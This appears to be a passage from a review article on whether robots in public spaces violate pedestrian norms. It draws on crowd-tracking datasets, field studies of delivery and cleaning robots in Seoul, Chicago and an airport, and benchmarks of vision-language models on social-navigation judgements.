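In JRDB, where the robot mostly stood still, the extra clearance was small and inconsistent, and the intrusion ratio stayed below 1.3.

The 0.23 m is the largest shift between the two distributions of distances, not an average. The researchers looked for it only among close passes, so it doesn't cover ordinary passes at a metre or more. In CrowdBot, the difference disappeared once the gap reached about 0.35 m in the two less crowded levels and about 0.20 m in the most crowded one. The pedestrians who passed closest therefore left the robot a little more room than they left each other.

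Crowding clearly reduced the extra clearance people gave the robot in SCAND, presumably because they had nowhere else to go. In CrowdBot, the extra clearance fell and then rose slightly as crowding increased, so the evidence for a crowding effect there is that the extra clearance was visible over a shorter range.

The 0.3 m limit for intrusions comes from earlier observations that pedestrians typically pass with 0.75 to 0.8 m between their centres, which leaves a gap of 0.25 to 0.3 m between people half a metre wide. In the least crowded SCAND scenes, nearby pedestrians had about ten times as many intrusions as the robot, although the robot took up more floor space.

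Some of that difference may come from companions walking together. The program removed pairs whose distance apart changed by less than 2 m while both were in view, since most of these were probably companions. Any companions it missed would add to the intrusions around pedestrians but not to those around the robot, which was not walking with companions. The filter also removed cases where a robot followed someone closely for a long time, which is arguably a violation itself.

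### Faster robots and wider gaps

Only CrowdBot had enough variation in robot speed to test whether people keep further from faster robots. For every additional metre per second of robot speed, the smallest gap grew by about 0.39 m at low density, 0.42 m at medium density and 0.20 m at high density. If Qolo sped up from 0.5 to 1 m/s, one would expect people to leave it about 20 cm more room on a quiet street and 10 cm more on a busy one. The gap grew by only 0.03 to 0.11 m for every additional metre per second of a pedestrian's own speed, so moving faster does not fully explain the extra space around the robot.

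This agrees with the laboratory finding that faster passes are less comfortable, but part of the pattern could arise because the robot slows down when people are near. Such a robot would have small gaps at low speeds even if nobody cared how fast it drove. Grouping the scenes by crowd density removes some of this problem. To remove the rest, researchers would have to set the robot's speed regardless of who was nearby.

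Wojcikiewicz and colleagues offer their figures as benchmarks that vary with density and speed, which is better than judging every robot by a fixed distance of 0.5 m. They also suggest that operators slow robots down in uncrowded areas, so that people don't feel they have to make as much room. But more clearance doesn't necessarily mean a robot is behaving better, because a robot that frightened everyone out of its way would also have wide gaps and hardly any intrusions.

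### Who made the room?

These distances don't show who gave way, and in SCAND the robot's driver probably did some of the moving. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) explain in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* that four people took turns steering the robots by joystick to demonstrate considerate driving, each walking about two metres behind the robot. The dataset with the largest extra clearance is therefore also the one in which people deliberately drove politely. Pedestrians may have been avoiding the driver as well as the robot.

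CrowdBot has a similar problem, because the distance between Qolo and pedestrians depended on how Qolo was steered. Paez-Granados, He and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation*, compared two obstacle-avoidance programs on Qolo and found that one passed closer to pedestrians. The minimum distance was significantly larger when the rider chose the direction and that program only helped to avoid obstacles.

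*Ecological Data Reveal Imbalances in Collision Avoidance Due to Groups' Social Interaction* (Gregorj, Yücel and colleagues, 2024) measured how far pedestrians in Japan strayed from their intended paths when one person met a pair. People walking alone deviated more than usual when they met a pair, while pairs absorbed in conversation hardly adjusted. The same measurement would show whether pedestrians do most of the avoiding when they meet a robot, provided that the researchers knew where the robot had been heading.

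### Unease, caution or courtesy

Even if pedestrians made all the extra room, their reasons would be uncertain. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues suggest that a faster robot seems more threatening. People might also keep away from a robot that doesn't frighten them because they can't predict what it will do. Around Qolo, they might be making room for a wheelchair user, as they would if no robot were involved. The recordings contain no ratings or interviews, so they cannot show whether anyone thought a robot was rude.

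The four datasets also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of speed. JackRabbot was mostly stationary and has a rounded, friendly look. Spot and Jackal were fast and have sharp edges and exposed hardware. Only Qolo carried a rider. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these differences and call for experiments that vary each one independently.

Average distances can also hide opposite reactions. For *PeRoI*, Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025) filmed pedestrians from above at two outdoor sites and labelled each person's response to a robot by hand. Depending on the robot, 26% to 34% of people avoided it, 2% to 8% approached it, and roughly two thirds walked on with little change. The share who approached is probably an underestimate, because the researchers discarded tracks of people who lingered or circled.

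Pedestrians' average distance from a four-legged robot was 3.24 m when it stood still and 3.41 m when it moved. Agrawal and colleagues take this as evidence that a moving robot repels people more strongly. However, 26% of people avoided the robot in both cases, and the moving condition included only 260 tracks. Detours to look at a robot can also cancel out detours to escape it when distances are averaged.

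### Walking around other people's conversations

All these measurements concern the space around individuals. *Invisible walls* (Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues, July 2026) reports four field experiments on the space between people who are talking. The researchers observed 4,911 pedestrians at the University of California, San Diego, and analysed about 3,500 after excluding, for example, people who were never on course to meet the actors.

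In most of the experiments, two actors stood on a busy path and the researchers recorded whether pedestrians walked between or around them. The first experiment varied whether the actors looked at each other or at a phone, whether they talked, and whether they stood 5 or 10 feet apart (about 1.5 or 3 m). The second varied which way they faced. In the third, a single actor stood in front of an information sign or a mural.

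The researchers report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If half of pedestrians walk between two actors who are looking at their phones, the odds are 1. An odds ratio of 0.34 would lower those odds to 0.34, a probability of about 25%.

| Actors' behaviour | Compared with | Odds ratio for walking between |
|---|---|---|
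| looking at each other in silence | looking at a phone in silence | 0.34 |
| talking while looking at a phone | silent while looking at a phone | 0.51 |
| standing 1.5 m apart | standing 3 m apart | 0.06 |
| standing face to face | each turned 45° away | 0.17 |
| standing face to face | standing back to back | 0.03 |
| one actor looking at a sign | the same actor looking at a phone | 0.22 |

Talking made no detectable difference once the actors were looking at each other, presumably because pedestrians already took them to be in conversation. Pedestrians avoided passing between a reader and an information sign about as much as between two people looking at each other, which suggests that they try not to interrupt other activities besides conversation. They did not avoid passing between the mural and someone looking at it. Terwilliger and colleagues speculate that the difference arises because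 a passer-by can easily block a sign, whereas a large mural is visible from many places.

The fourth experiment tested whether people were simply avoiding an obstacle. Ninety-nine students who thought they were in a memory study returned through an outdoor hallway. At its entrance were two actors facing each other, two chairs facing each other, or nothing. Everyone walked between the chairs, but only 6 of 51 walked between the actors. The width of the gap therefore can't explain the difference, but personal space still might, since someone passing midway between two people 1.5 m apart comes within 0.8 m of both. The second experiment is better evidence on that point because the actors always stood 3 m apart and only the direction they faced changed.

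The odds that a pedestrian walked between the actors were also 2.77 times as high if someone else had done so in the previous 5 seconds, after adjusting for crowding and the time within the hour. In one case, 22 people walked around two silent actors who were staring at each other, until a group of three walked between them. Of the next 19 people, 12 did the same according to the main text, or 15 according to the supplement. The researchers did not arrange for anyone to walk through first, so the evidence that people copy each other is weaker than the evidence for the effects of gaze or body orientation.

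### A protected area that belongs to a group

If a delivery robot drives midway between two people who are talking 3 m apart, it passes about 1.5 m from each of them. This is outside the personal zone of 1.2 m, so the usual distance measures do not register a violation. Enlarging the circle around each person to a radius of 1.6 m would flag this pass, but it would also flag an acceptable pass beside someone standing alone and a pass between two strangers with their backs to each other.

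A detector could instead assign an area to the whole group. *Proxemics and Permeability of the Pedestrian Group* (Albeaik, Alsallum and Alrished, 2025) uses two nested shapes. The inner one is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every member. For a pair, this is the line between them. The outer one is a circle around the group's centre that reaches its furthest member. For the two people in conversation, the circle has a radius of 1.5 m and the robot drives straight through its centre.

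Albeaik and colleagues report that outsiders intruded on fewer than 10% of the groups in recorded crowds. That figure excludes intrusions that the group itself caused or that happened while it was forming, breaking up or meeting another group. With all intrusions included, their tables show intrusions on 9 of 59 groups (15%) in one dataset and 48 of 206 (23%) in another. A detector therefore needs to know what a group is doing as well as its shape.

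Other recordings from Japan support this. Gregorj, Yücel and colleagues (2023), in *Social aspects of collision avoidance*, projected each lone walker's path in a straight line from about 4 m away and compared it with the path the person took. Walkers deviated for pairs who were interacting but hardly at all for other pairs. They also walked between the two people less often when the pair was interacting more intensely. The researchers note that close pairs also leave a narrower gap, so courtesy may not fully explain this.

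To detect this kind of violation, a robot would have to recognise who belongs together, where they are looking and which way they are facing, and update its judgement when a conversation ends. *Real-time Recognition of Human Interactions from a Single RGB-D Camera* (2025) compares a robot's route with and without recognition of such groups. Existing recordings could provide test cases, since Karnan and colleagues tagged 38 instances of passing a group in conversation and six of crossing a standing queue.

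Learning the rule from what most people do would be risky. After one person walks between two people who are talking, others may follow, and a robot that imitates them would do the same even though the conversation is still going on. The robot could also copy a bias, as it could with race and passing distances. In the first San Diego experiment, the odds that pedestrians would walk between two women were about twice the odds for two men, although the third experiment found no such difference.

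## Field observation of robots on pavements and in stations

Field researchers can follow a robot for days, watch what happens before and after it gets in someone's way, and talk to the people involved. They see far fewer encounters than the thousands captured in crowd recordings, but those recordings don't show why people moved as they did. Field researchers have found that people make room for robots almost constantly and rarely complain on the spot, though some object later to the city or the press. A blocked pavement causes the most difficulty for people who can't walk around the robot.

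### Cleaning robots in an airport

For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two cleaning robots, one chest-high and one hip-high, working in a large European airport. From six hours of video, they picked 40 noteworthy incidents and transcribed 22 short clips moment by moment. They chose clips that illustrate difficulties, so the study shows what can go wrong but not how often.

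In one clip, a couple and a mother with a child were walking towards a robot that would probably have been out of their way if it had kept going. It stopped in their path, so they stopped too. After a few seconds they walked around it, one group on each side. The robot then set off again towards the mother, who had to pull her child along to get past. Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, in which people can't tell whether a stopped robot is letting them go first or is stuck. If the robot were scored only on its distance from people, this stop could count as cautious.

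In another clip, a robot drove towards the gap between the first and second of three people queuing at a café. There was nothing beyond the gap except the counter. They moved apart to let the robot through, but it stopped, wiggled from side to side, then turned and went around the queue, where the third person had to step out of its way. The robot disturbed everyone in the queue but took nobody's turn, so a count of who went first would not register a violation.

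A robot went back and forth outside the toilets among people waiting for their companions. It drove between a couple and their luggage, so they had to grab their bags, and later stopped right in front of the door.

A robot began cleaning an empty airport gate area. When a plane arrived, the robot got stuck among the disembarking passengers until a supervisor drove it away. Karwowski and colleagues recommend mapping in advance the places a robot should keep clear, but a map alone would not have helped here because the area became a busy passage only when the plane arrived.

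Brown and colleagues ask whether such robots are good enough. The robots mostly avoided collisions, saved the cleaning staff time and delayed passengers only briefly. But small frustrations add up, and the cleaners had to position, supervise and rescue the robots. The case for tolerating them also weakens as fleets grow, because a passenger who may not mind walking around one robot a month will probably mind doing it ten times between security and the gate.

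### "Robot privilege" in Seoul

For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, researchers spent a week walking alongside delivery robots in each of two districts of Seoul, usually from 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. One was a business district with about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day, and the other was a quieter area of offices and new housing. The robots were just over 70 cm tall and had been in service for more than a year, so the novelty had largely worn off.

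Cheon and Shin (2026) report more than 120 hours of fieldwork over two weeks in two Seoul districts in *Is Robot Labor Labor?*. They also interviewed people at 15 participating businesses and spoke briefly with more than 30 others who regularly share space with the robots, such as couriers, street cleaners and leaflet distributors. The two papers have the same authors and almost certainly describe the same fieldwork, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

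In both districts, people consistently gave way to the robots, which rarely yielded themselves. When someone was in a robot's path, it sounded a car-like horn or played a polite female voice announcing a delivery and asking to pass. Cheon and Shin call this pattern "robot privilege", an unspoken expectation that people will yield to robots and not the other way round.

Cheon and Shin observed that the robots used horns and voice messages almost exclusively on people, and steered silently around dogs, signs, delivery boxes and other robots. One robot honked repeatedly at a leaflet distributor who was absorbed in a phone, but silently detoured around a barking dog. Cheon and Shin argue that this design makes pedestrians responsible for avoiding the robot.

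A more innocent explanation is that a person can understand a horn and step aside in a second, whereas a horn has no effect on a box and may upset a dog. A person is also harder to go around than a sign, because the person may move at any moment. But a robot that can get around a barking dog can presumably get around someone standing still, so in at least some cases it could have gone around the person instead.

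It is hard to judge how many cases were like this because Cheon and Shin give no counts of honks or detours and don't report how much room the robots had each time. The robots did not always find a way around objects. One shopkeeper said that a robot blocked by a parked bike sometimes waits until someone moves it.

Company employees in ordinary clothes followed the robots, hid from customers, and adjusted the robots' routes and speed when necessary. Employees may therefore have controlled some of the robots' behaviour, including movements that pedestrians gave way to.

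Despite these gaps, the finding is relevant to how researchers measure considerate behaviour. Wenzel and Probst propose a score that credits whichever party avoids a collision. The Seoul robots would do badly on such a score, however much space people left them. Trajectories also don't record the horn, so they don't show whether a pedestrian made room for a silent robot or obeyed a honk.

### How passers-by respond

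People may most often fail to notice a robot in difficulty. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, used a Wizard of Oz robot about 60 cm high that looked like an ordinary delivery robot. They drove it up to a puddle full of leaves on a university campus in Sydney and left it there, as if it couldn't decide whether to continue. Two lenses on the robot flipped open, and anyone who bent down to look through them could read about the problem and tell the robot what to do.

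In 15.5 hours at three sites, people intervened 29 times. Yu and colleagues' estimates of foot traffic imply that about 13,000 people walked past, or roughly 450 for each intervention. The rate was about one in 200 at the two quieter sites and one in 930 on a main path to public transport. The rate was lowest on the busy path even though it was the only site where they tried a version of the robot that both waved a flag and beeped.

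Most people walked past without noticing the robot. Those who noticed it usually stared and kept walking, though some stopped, took photographs or walked around it. A few looked for whoever was in charge. In 23 of the 29 interventions, people told the robot to go ahead or gave it other spoken advice. In four they cleared its path, and in two they pushed it. Groups often laughed, called the robot cute and cheered when it moved.

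People also help robots without being asked. Brown and colleagues cite fieldwork in Tallinn in which passers-by freed delivery robots from snow, and Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reports the same in Chicago. In Seoul, a delivery driver who knew the robots' timetable told Cheon and Shin that he moved his cart aside at lunchtime, when two robots came past together.

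Laughter is harder to interpret. In Sydney, people mostly laughed while enjoying themselves, and 13 of the 24 people interviewed after engaging with the robot described the experience positively. But people in the airport queue also laughed when the robot turned towards one of them after disrupting the line. A program that counted laughter as approval would give both robots good scores.

Open scolding seems to be rare. A woman handing out flyers in Seoul told a robot to "move along quickly", and office workers grumbled about the robots to each other. Wilkins (2026), in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*, reports a more extreme case, in which a retired professor was willing to risk arrest in a peaceful protest against the delivery robots in her neighbourhood. She was objecting to the whole fleet, so her protest does not show how people react when a single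 robot gets in their way.

People sometimes make a robot's odd behaviour seem sensible when they explain it to each other. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Playing the Robot's Advocate*, recorded 200 conversations between visitors and a Pepper robot at a science museum in Paris. In one, a girl laughed and jumped towards the robot. Its software had detected a sound without recognisable words, so it said "Pardon?" The girl protested that she hadn't said anything. The two adults with her treated the lapse in manners as hers, replying that the robot had introduced itself and she had not, so she told it her name.

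In another conversation, a man got no answer from the robot, and his companions explained that he was interrupting its dance. The robot then told him how to make it stop dancing. When he followed the instructions, it answered that it wasn't dancing, and one of his companions said it was trolling him. Rudaz and Licoppe argue that the robot seemed socially competent because the people around it interpreted its behaviour in ways that made it fit the situation.

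They don't report how often this happened, and museum visitors have more reason to be charitable than travellers late for a flight. The people who explained the robot's behaviour were also companions of the person talking to it, not strangers trying to get past. Still, anyone who judges a robot by how smoothly its encounters go should check how much the people around it contributed.

### Why stepping aside is weak evidence of approval

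Josh Robertson, a Chicago resident, was walking with his family when a delivery robot came towards them with its headlights on. He recalls in CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* that they "instinctively got out of its way". Robertson later started a petition against the robots, but a video of the encounter would presumably have shown only a cooperative family and a robot making good progress.

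Yu and colleagues asked 21 people who had noticed the stuck robot why they had walked on. Nine had not realised that it needed help, and three were in a hurry. Of the other nine, who understood that it was in difficulty, five thought that they shouldn't interfere with someone else's property, and three felt unqualified to help. The interviews show that people can behave identically towards a robot for quite different reasons. They don't measure annoyance, because they were about helping and the robot wasn't necessarily in anyone's way.

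Ignoring a robot can be a way of refusing it. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, cite a field study of a robotic rubbish bin in which many people deliberately ignored the bin when they did not want it to approach. An observer could mistake this refusal for indifference or even approval.

People may also keep quiet because there is nobody to complain to. Passengers outside the airport toilets stared at the robot blocking the door. Researchers and cleaning staff accompanied the airport robots, but passengers may not have known who was responsible, and few would interrupt a journey to find out. Even when people could object directly to the offender, as with Milgram's queue-jumpers, they often did not.

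People who don't complain about robots may still accept them. The Seoul researchers found that people who worked on the street were generally not bothered by the robots. Casual passers-by called them cute, but people who saw them every day used *giteukhada*, a Korean word meaning roughly admirable or clever, which older people often use to praise a child for completing an errand. These interviews are much better evidence of acceptance than the absence of complaints, but the findings are specific to the place, because many people in these districts regarded the robots as a sign of national progress and some of the participating businesses had close ties to the robot companies.

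The same group of people can react differently to a robot within an hour. Office workers heading out for lunch said a robot was in the way, while those coming back tended to find it endearing, and some patted it. The pavement was crowded at lunchtime and the robots kept stopping and honking, so the robots' behaviour had changed as well as people's moods. A survey done only at 2 pm would make the robots look more popular than they were at noon.

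### Do people keep their distance from robots?

People in Seoul touched the robots freely, fiddled with their antennas and opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* concludes that people often gave the robots no personal space. In the recordings from Lausanne and Austin, pedestrians left moving robots slightly more room than they left each other, which seems to contradict this conclusion.

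Much of the disagreement comes from who approached whom. The recordings cover pedestrians who were about to pass close to a robot, which was usually moving. In many of the Seoul examples, a person chose to walk up to a robot, sometimes a parked one. Someone who opens the lid of a parked robot controls the distance and can step back at any time. The Stanford recordings support this explanation, since the robot there mostly stood still and people left it little extra room.

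Speed probably contributes too. The Seoul robots often paused for pedestrians and bikes, and the researchers found them slower than the Starship delivery robots common on American campuses. Size explains less. A robot that reaches an adult's knee or thigh is less imposing than a standing wheelchair with a rider, but people left the most extra room for the Austin robots, which were not much bigger than those in Seoul. However, a human driver walked behind the Austin robots, which complicates the comparison.

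Some people in Seoul came close to a robot only because they had not seen it. In the business district, pedestrians walked fast and looked ahead or at their phones, so they often avoided robots at the last moment. The short distance between person and robot in these near-collisions doesn't mean the person was comfortable with it.

The methods also detect different behaviour. The researchers in Seoul took notes and photographs and reported no measured distances. An observer walking beside a robot could not reliably see that passers-by give it 10 cm more room than they give each other, but would easily notice and remember someone patting it. A program that compares thousands of distances would detect the 10 cm difference and hardly register the pat. Both findings could therefore be true of the same street.

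The recordings are the better guide to how much room a moving robot should leave, because they show passes in which the robot helped determine the distance.

### Blocked pavements and kerb ramps

Coco delivery robots clogged a Chicago pavement at the end of August 2026. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* places the incident in the Lincoln Park neighbourhood. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco said a deployment error had created a temporary cluster, which its team cleared "within minutes". The company said it had since fixed the routing behaviour and added safeguards against a recurrence.

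The explanation is plausible, since robots leaving one station together could easily bunch up. The operator also apologised, which it doesn't have to do when nobody is hurt. But it didn't say in its statement how many people had to go around the robots or whether anyone was unable to. The fix addresses an unusual fault and would not necessarily help when a single robot stops in the middle of a pavement.

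In Pittsburgh in 2019, a single robot stopped on a kerb ramp and blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to get off the road. According to Han and colleagues, the company briefly withdrew the robot after she described the incident on Twitter. She also faced a backlash from people who accused her of "whining" because no car had hit her.

Her critics judged the incident by its outcome, a short delay without injury, and by that standard the violation was minor. Most pedestrians would have stepped over the kerb beside the ramp and forgotten about it, but she had to wait in the road until the robot moved.

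This difference is also a problem for measures that add up lost time. If an airport robot delays 500 passengers by five seconds each, the total delay is about 42 minutes. If another robot keeps one wheelchair user in the road for a minute, the total is one minute. By this measure, the airport robot is about 42 times worse, although hardly anyone would choose a minute in the road over a five-second delay. An obstruction measure therefore has to account for where people wait and what alternatives they have.

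Robots and wheelchair users are likely to meet at ramps because a robot with small wheels cannot easily climb a kerb and often has to take the wheelchair-accessible route. Cheon and Shin saw robots stall at ramps in Seoul. In Chicago, Robertson says the reports sent to his petition include problems for people who use wheelchairs, walkers and crutches, though CBS News does not say how many happened at ramps.

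Han and colleagues interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who felt they would have to compete with robots for space on the pavement. The interviewers used pictures and videos of robots to prompt discussion, so the answers are partly about imagined encounters. The researchers also interviewed eight roboticists, who said companies often address accessibility only after problems arise. The Pittsburgh incident fits this description, since the company acted after a public complaint.

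The law doesn't necessarily resolve the conflict. Pennsylvania has since classified delivery robots as pedestrians and allows them to weigh up to 500 pounds (about 227 kg) unloaded and travel at up to 12 miles per hour (19 km/h). A human pedestrian may also stand on a ramp but will usually move when asked, so giving robots similar rights makes sense only if they can do the same.

### What operators say in their defence

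Chicago's two operators argue that critics should compare the robots with the vehicles they replace. Serve told Axios that two-ton cars handle about 90% of last-mile deliveries, and that fewer cars would make streets safer and reduce congestion and emissions. Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, says in WBEZ's *Inside the debate behind Chicago’s food delivery robots* (2026) that without the robot, a burrito would arrive in a car, a truck or something else.

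This is a serious argument, because a car can kill someone, and a driver who stops on a crossing or in front of a ramp also blocks people's way. Serve and Coco add that their robots go no faster than 5 miles per hour (8 km/h), slow down near pedestrians and follow the city's rules. They also say that their teams review the available evidence when someone reports a safety problem.

How much the argument justifies depends on whether robot deliveries replace car trips. Some may instead replace bicycle deliveries, or orders that customers would have collected on foot. The gains and losses also fall on different people. Fewer cars would help everyone who crosses the road, but the robots take space from people on the pavement, including those who would never have ordered a delivery. The Chicago Department of Transportation rightly asked whether robots can safely replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing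 other sidewalk users".

### What complaints can and cannot establish

Axios reported that by 8 December 2025 more than 2,350 people had signed Robertson's petition to pause the Chicago pilot programme, and over 350 had submitted incident reports. By March 2026, the petition had about 3,700 signatures. CBS News reported early in the campaign that the most common complaint was obstruction, with robots stopping in the middle of pavements or crossings.

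Alderman Bill Conway, whose ward was the first testing ground, told Axios that his office had received only "a handful of questions" from residents. In the 1st Ward, the alderman refused to let the robots expand after 83.7% of survey respondents strongly disagreed with the plan. The wards differ, but their residents' views were also collected differently. Conway was describing people who contacted his office on their own initiative, while residents of the 1st Ward were asked directly. People with strong opinions are also more likely to answer such a survey, so the share of all residents who strongly disagreed may differ from 83.7%.

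The petition can overstate how often robots cause trouble because it attracts people who already object to them, and several people may report the same robot. According to a copy of the campaign's page, *Chicago sidewalks are for people*, more than 900 people had used its incident form by early 2026, but some used it to express concerns about surveillance, so not every entry describes an incident.

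The press favours events that look dramatic or end in injury. ABC7 Chicago mentions two robots, one from each operator, that crashed into bus shelters earlier in 2026. CBS News interviewed a man who needed stitches after he stumbled over a robot and its flag hit his eyelid. These cases matter, but they are not minor norm violations and are little help in estimating how often robots cause mild annoyance.

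Minor violations are also the easiest to miss. Someone who loses five seconds behind a robot has little reason to fill in a form, and a person who avoids a street because of the robots leaves no record there. Close passes and queue-cutting are probably even less likely than obstruction to lead to complaints, because they are over before anyone can report them. The operators must report injuries to the city, according to CBS News, but that rule does not cover minor violations.

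Complaints can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many people encountered the robots. Even then, the same number of complaints could reflect a rare problem or a common one, depending on what share of annoyed people complain. Suppose 75 robots, the number that Serve deploys each day according to WBEZ, each meet 200 people a day. Over 90 days, that makes 1.35 million encounters. If they produced 350 reports, there would be one for about every 3,900 encounters. But if only one in a hundred annoyed people reported it, the robots would have annoyed about one in every 39 people they met.

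Chicago has better sources of information than the petition. According to Popular Science, incidents became common enough that the city created a category for them in 311, its non-emergency complaint service. The transportation department told WBEZ that it and the business affairs department review monthly reports from both operators. The 311 complaints have the advantage of being collected by the city rather than a campaign, but they are not independent of the campaign because the petition's page urges supporters to file them.

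The City of Chicago (2022) said the pilot was meant to determine how robots could fit into existing pavement traffic. Grocery Dive reported that the city would probably assess the pilot partway through, using 311 complaints and feedback from operators and food vendors. It also reported that researchers who had looked at earlier pilots thought pavement robots were not ready for permanent programmes. In March 2026, Robertson was still calling on Chicago to release its data on safety and accessibility.

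In December 2026, CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reported that the service had reached neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents. The pilot ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. Most of the early complaints came from the North Side, so the council cannot assume that South Side residents will be content with the robots because few of them have complained in the past.

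## Recognising violations automatically, from the scene and from people's reactions

Complaints miss most minor violations, so an operator needs software to measure how often its robots annoy people. The software could analyse the scene, for example to detect that the robot is standing in a doorway someone wants to use, or it could look for people's reactions, such as a frown, a sidestep or a muttered remark. By 2025, the best models described busy scenes about as well as an ordinary person, but they were much less reliable at identifying which norm mattered. Detectors that rely on people's reactions raise too many false alarms to be used yet for judging single encounters.

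### How to ask a model about a clip

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. In *SocialNav-SUB*, Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested such models on 60 crowded scenes from SCAND, the recordings in which people steered robots considerately around Austin. Each scene is a 2.5-second clip of ten frames. Software marks the pedestrians with numbered circles and plots them on a map seen from above. The model receives these pictures with a question, such as what the robot is most likely doing with respect to Person 3, and must choose from a list: avoiding, overtaking, following, yielding to or not considering that person.

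The researchers first ask the model where each person is, then whether they end up closer to the robot, and finally who is reacting to whom. Later prompts include the model's earlier answers, so if it has placed Person 3 far to the left, it can use this to conclude that the robot isn't avoiding her. When the researchers left out these answers, GPT-4o's agreement with people on the social questions fell from 47% to 35%.

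There are 4,968 questions in total. At least five people answered the questions for each scene, looking at the same pictures as the models.

### Scoring answers when people disagree

The raters often disagreed, so there is no simple answer key. Munje and colleagues instead use the probability of agreement, which is the share of raters who gave the same answer as the model, averaged over all questions:

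PA = (1/N_Q) Σ_q [ (1/N_H) Σᵢ 1(A_q = A_q,i) ]

N_Q is the number of questions and N_H is the number of raters per question. A_q is the model's answer to question q and A_q,i is rater i's answer. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

If the raters are split, even the best possible answer gets a low score. The consensus-weighted version corrects for this by dividing the agreement on each question by HA_q, the share of raters who chose the most popular answer:

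CWPA = (1/N_Q) Σ_q [ (1/(N_H · HA_q)) Σᵢ 1(A_q = A_q,i) ]

Suppose five raters watch a robot slow down near a woman. Three say it is yielding to her, one says it is avoiding her, and one says it is not considering her. All five agree that the robot is not considering a man in the distance.

| Question | Model's answer | Raters who agree | Agreement | Consensus-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the woman | yielding to | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
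| the woman | avoiding | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| the man | not considering | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the man | avoiding | 0 of 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A model that outputs "avoiding" for the woman and "not considering" for the man gets a PA of 0.60 and a CWPA of about 0.67. The weighting penalises a wrong answer more when everyone finds the right one obvious than when people are divided.

Both scores reward a model for matching the majority, which is a problem for some norm violations. If only one of five raters, a wheelchair user, objects to a robot parked beside a kerb ramp, a model that agrees with that rater scores 0.20, or 0.25 with the weighting.

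### A close race with a few simple rules

Munje and colleagues compared the models with individual raters, with the raters' most common answer, and with a set of hand-written rules that use only the pedestrians' estimated positions:

| Source of answers | PA, all questions | CWPA, all questions | PA, social questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
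| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| LLaVa-Next-Video | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

The best model, o4-mini, scored slightly higher than the average person but lower than the rules. The rules' overall lead of 0.02 is too small to support a strong conclusion, since all the questions come from 60 scenes. Their lead was wider on the social questions.

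Some of these scores overstate how well the models interpret a scene. LLaVa-Next-Video's answers matched the raters' only 5% of the time on where a person stood at the start of a clip, but 79% of the time on whether the robot affected that person's movement. A model that located people so poorly is very unlikely to have inferred the robot's effect on them from the video. Presumably it answered "no" almost every time, which is usually right because the robot doesn't affect most pedestrians in a crowd.

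The same imbalance helps the better models. When asked what the robot was doing with respect to a person, o4-mini chose "not considering" 84% of the time, and that answer was rarely far off. It seldom chose "yielding to", and in 57% of the cases where it did, no rater had given that answer. The same was true of 85% of GPT-4o's "yielding to" answers. This option, the one most closely tied to good manners, was among those the models got wrong most often.

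The test also leaves out most of what a violation detector would need. None of its questions are about whether the robot behaved badly, and the people driving it were trying to be considerate. The obstruction questions cover only whether a pedestrian is in the robot's way, not whether the robot is blocking a pedestrian. A 2.5-second clip is too short to establish who reached an elevator first.

### Seeing the scene but missing the norm

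A model could correctly describe a robot standing still in a café doorway with three people in front of it, but wrongly classify the robot as politely waiting for them. The error comes from applying the norm of giving way when the relevant norm is keeping the door clear.

*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a test designed to measure how often this kind of mistake happens. It has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of everyday life, many chosen because norms conflict. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the person filming has a reason to help and a reason to keep a safe distance. The model has to choose the most appropriate of five actions and the best justification for it.

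People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and always picking the same option would have scored 25.3%. The researchers also read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions. More than 70% of the errors came from reasoning about norms, such as prioritising the wrong norm, and fewer than 25% came from misperceiving the scene.

The models in that test are now old. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) also found, in *NoRA*, that people often disagreed with the preferred actions in the test's answer key, mainly because those actions neglected safety and coordination. For example, the preferred action for a video of someone mowing a lawn was about clearing up afterwards and ignored the mowing. This is compatible with the human score of 92.4%, since people can identify the best of five listed options even if they would do something else themselves.

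Li and colleagues therefore removed the options and asked 12 newer models to write down the visible facts, the reasonable next actions and the reasons linking the two. They compared the results with human annotations of 190 clips. GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 0.42 for facts and 0.37 for actions, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the other models' scores for actions were even further below their scores for facts.

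These scores can't be read as percentages of competence. When three people each wrote a single next action for 30 of the clips, their answers matched the annotations at only 0.26 on average. GPT-5.2 scored 0.37 with a single action for each of the 190 clips. The conditions differed, so this doesn't prove that the model is better than people, but it does make the low scores weaker evidence of incompetence. Even trained annotators agreed less about which action to choose (0.61) than about what was visible (0.82). Some of a model's apparent failure to find the right norm is ordinary disagreement about what to do.

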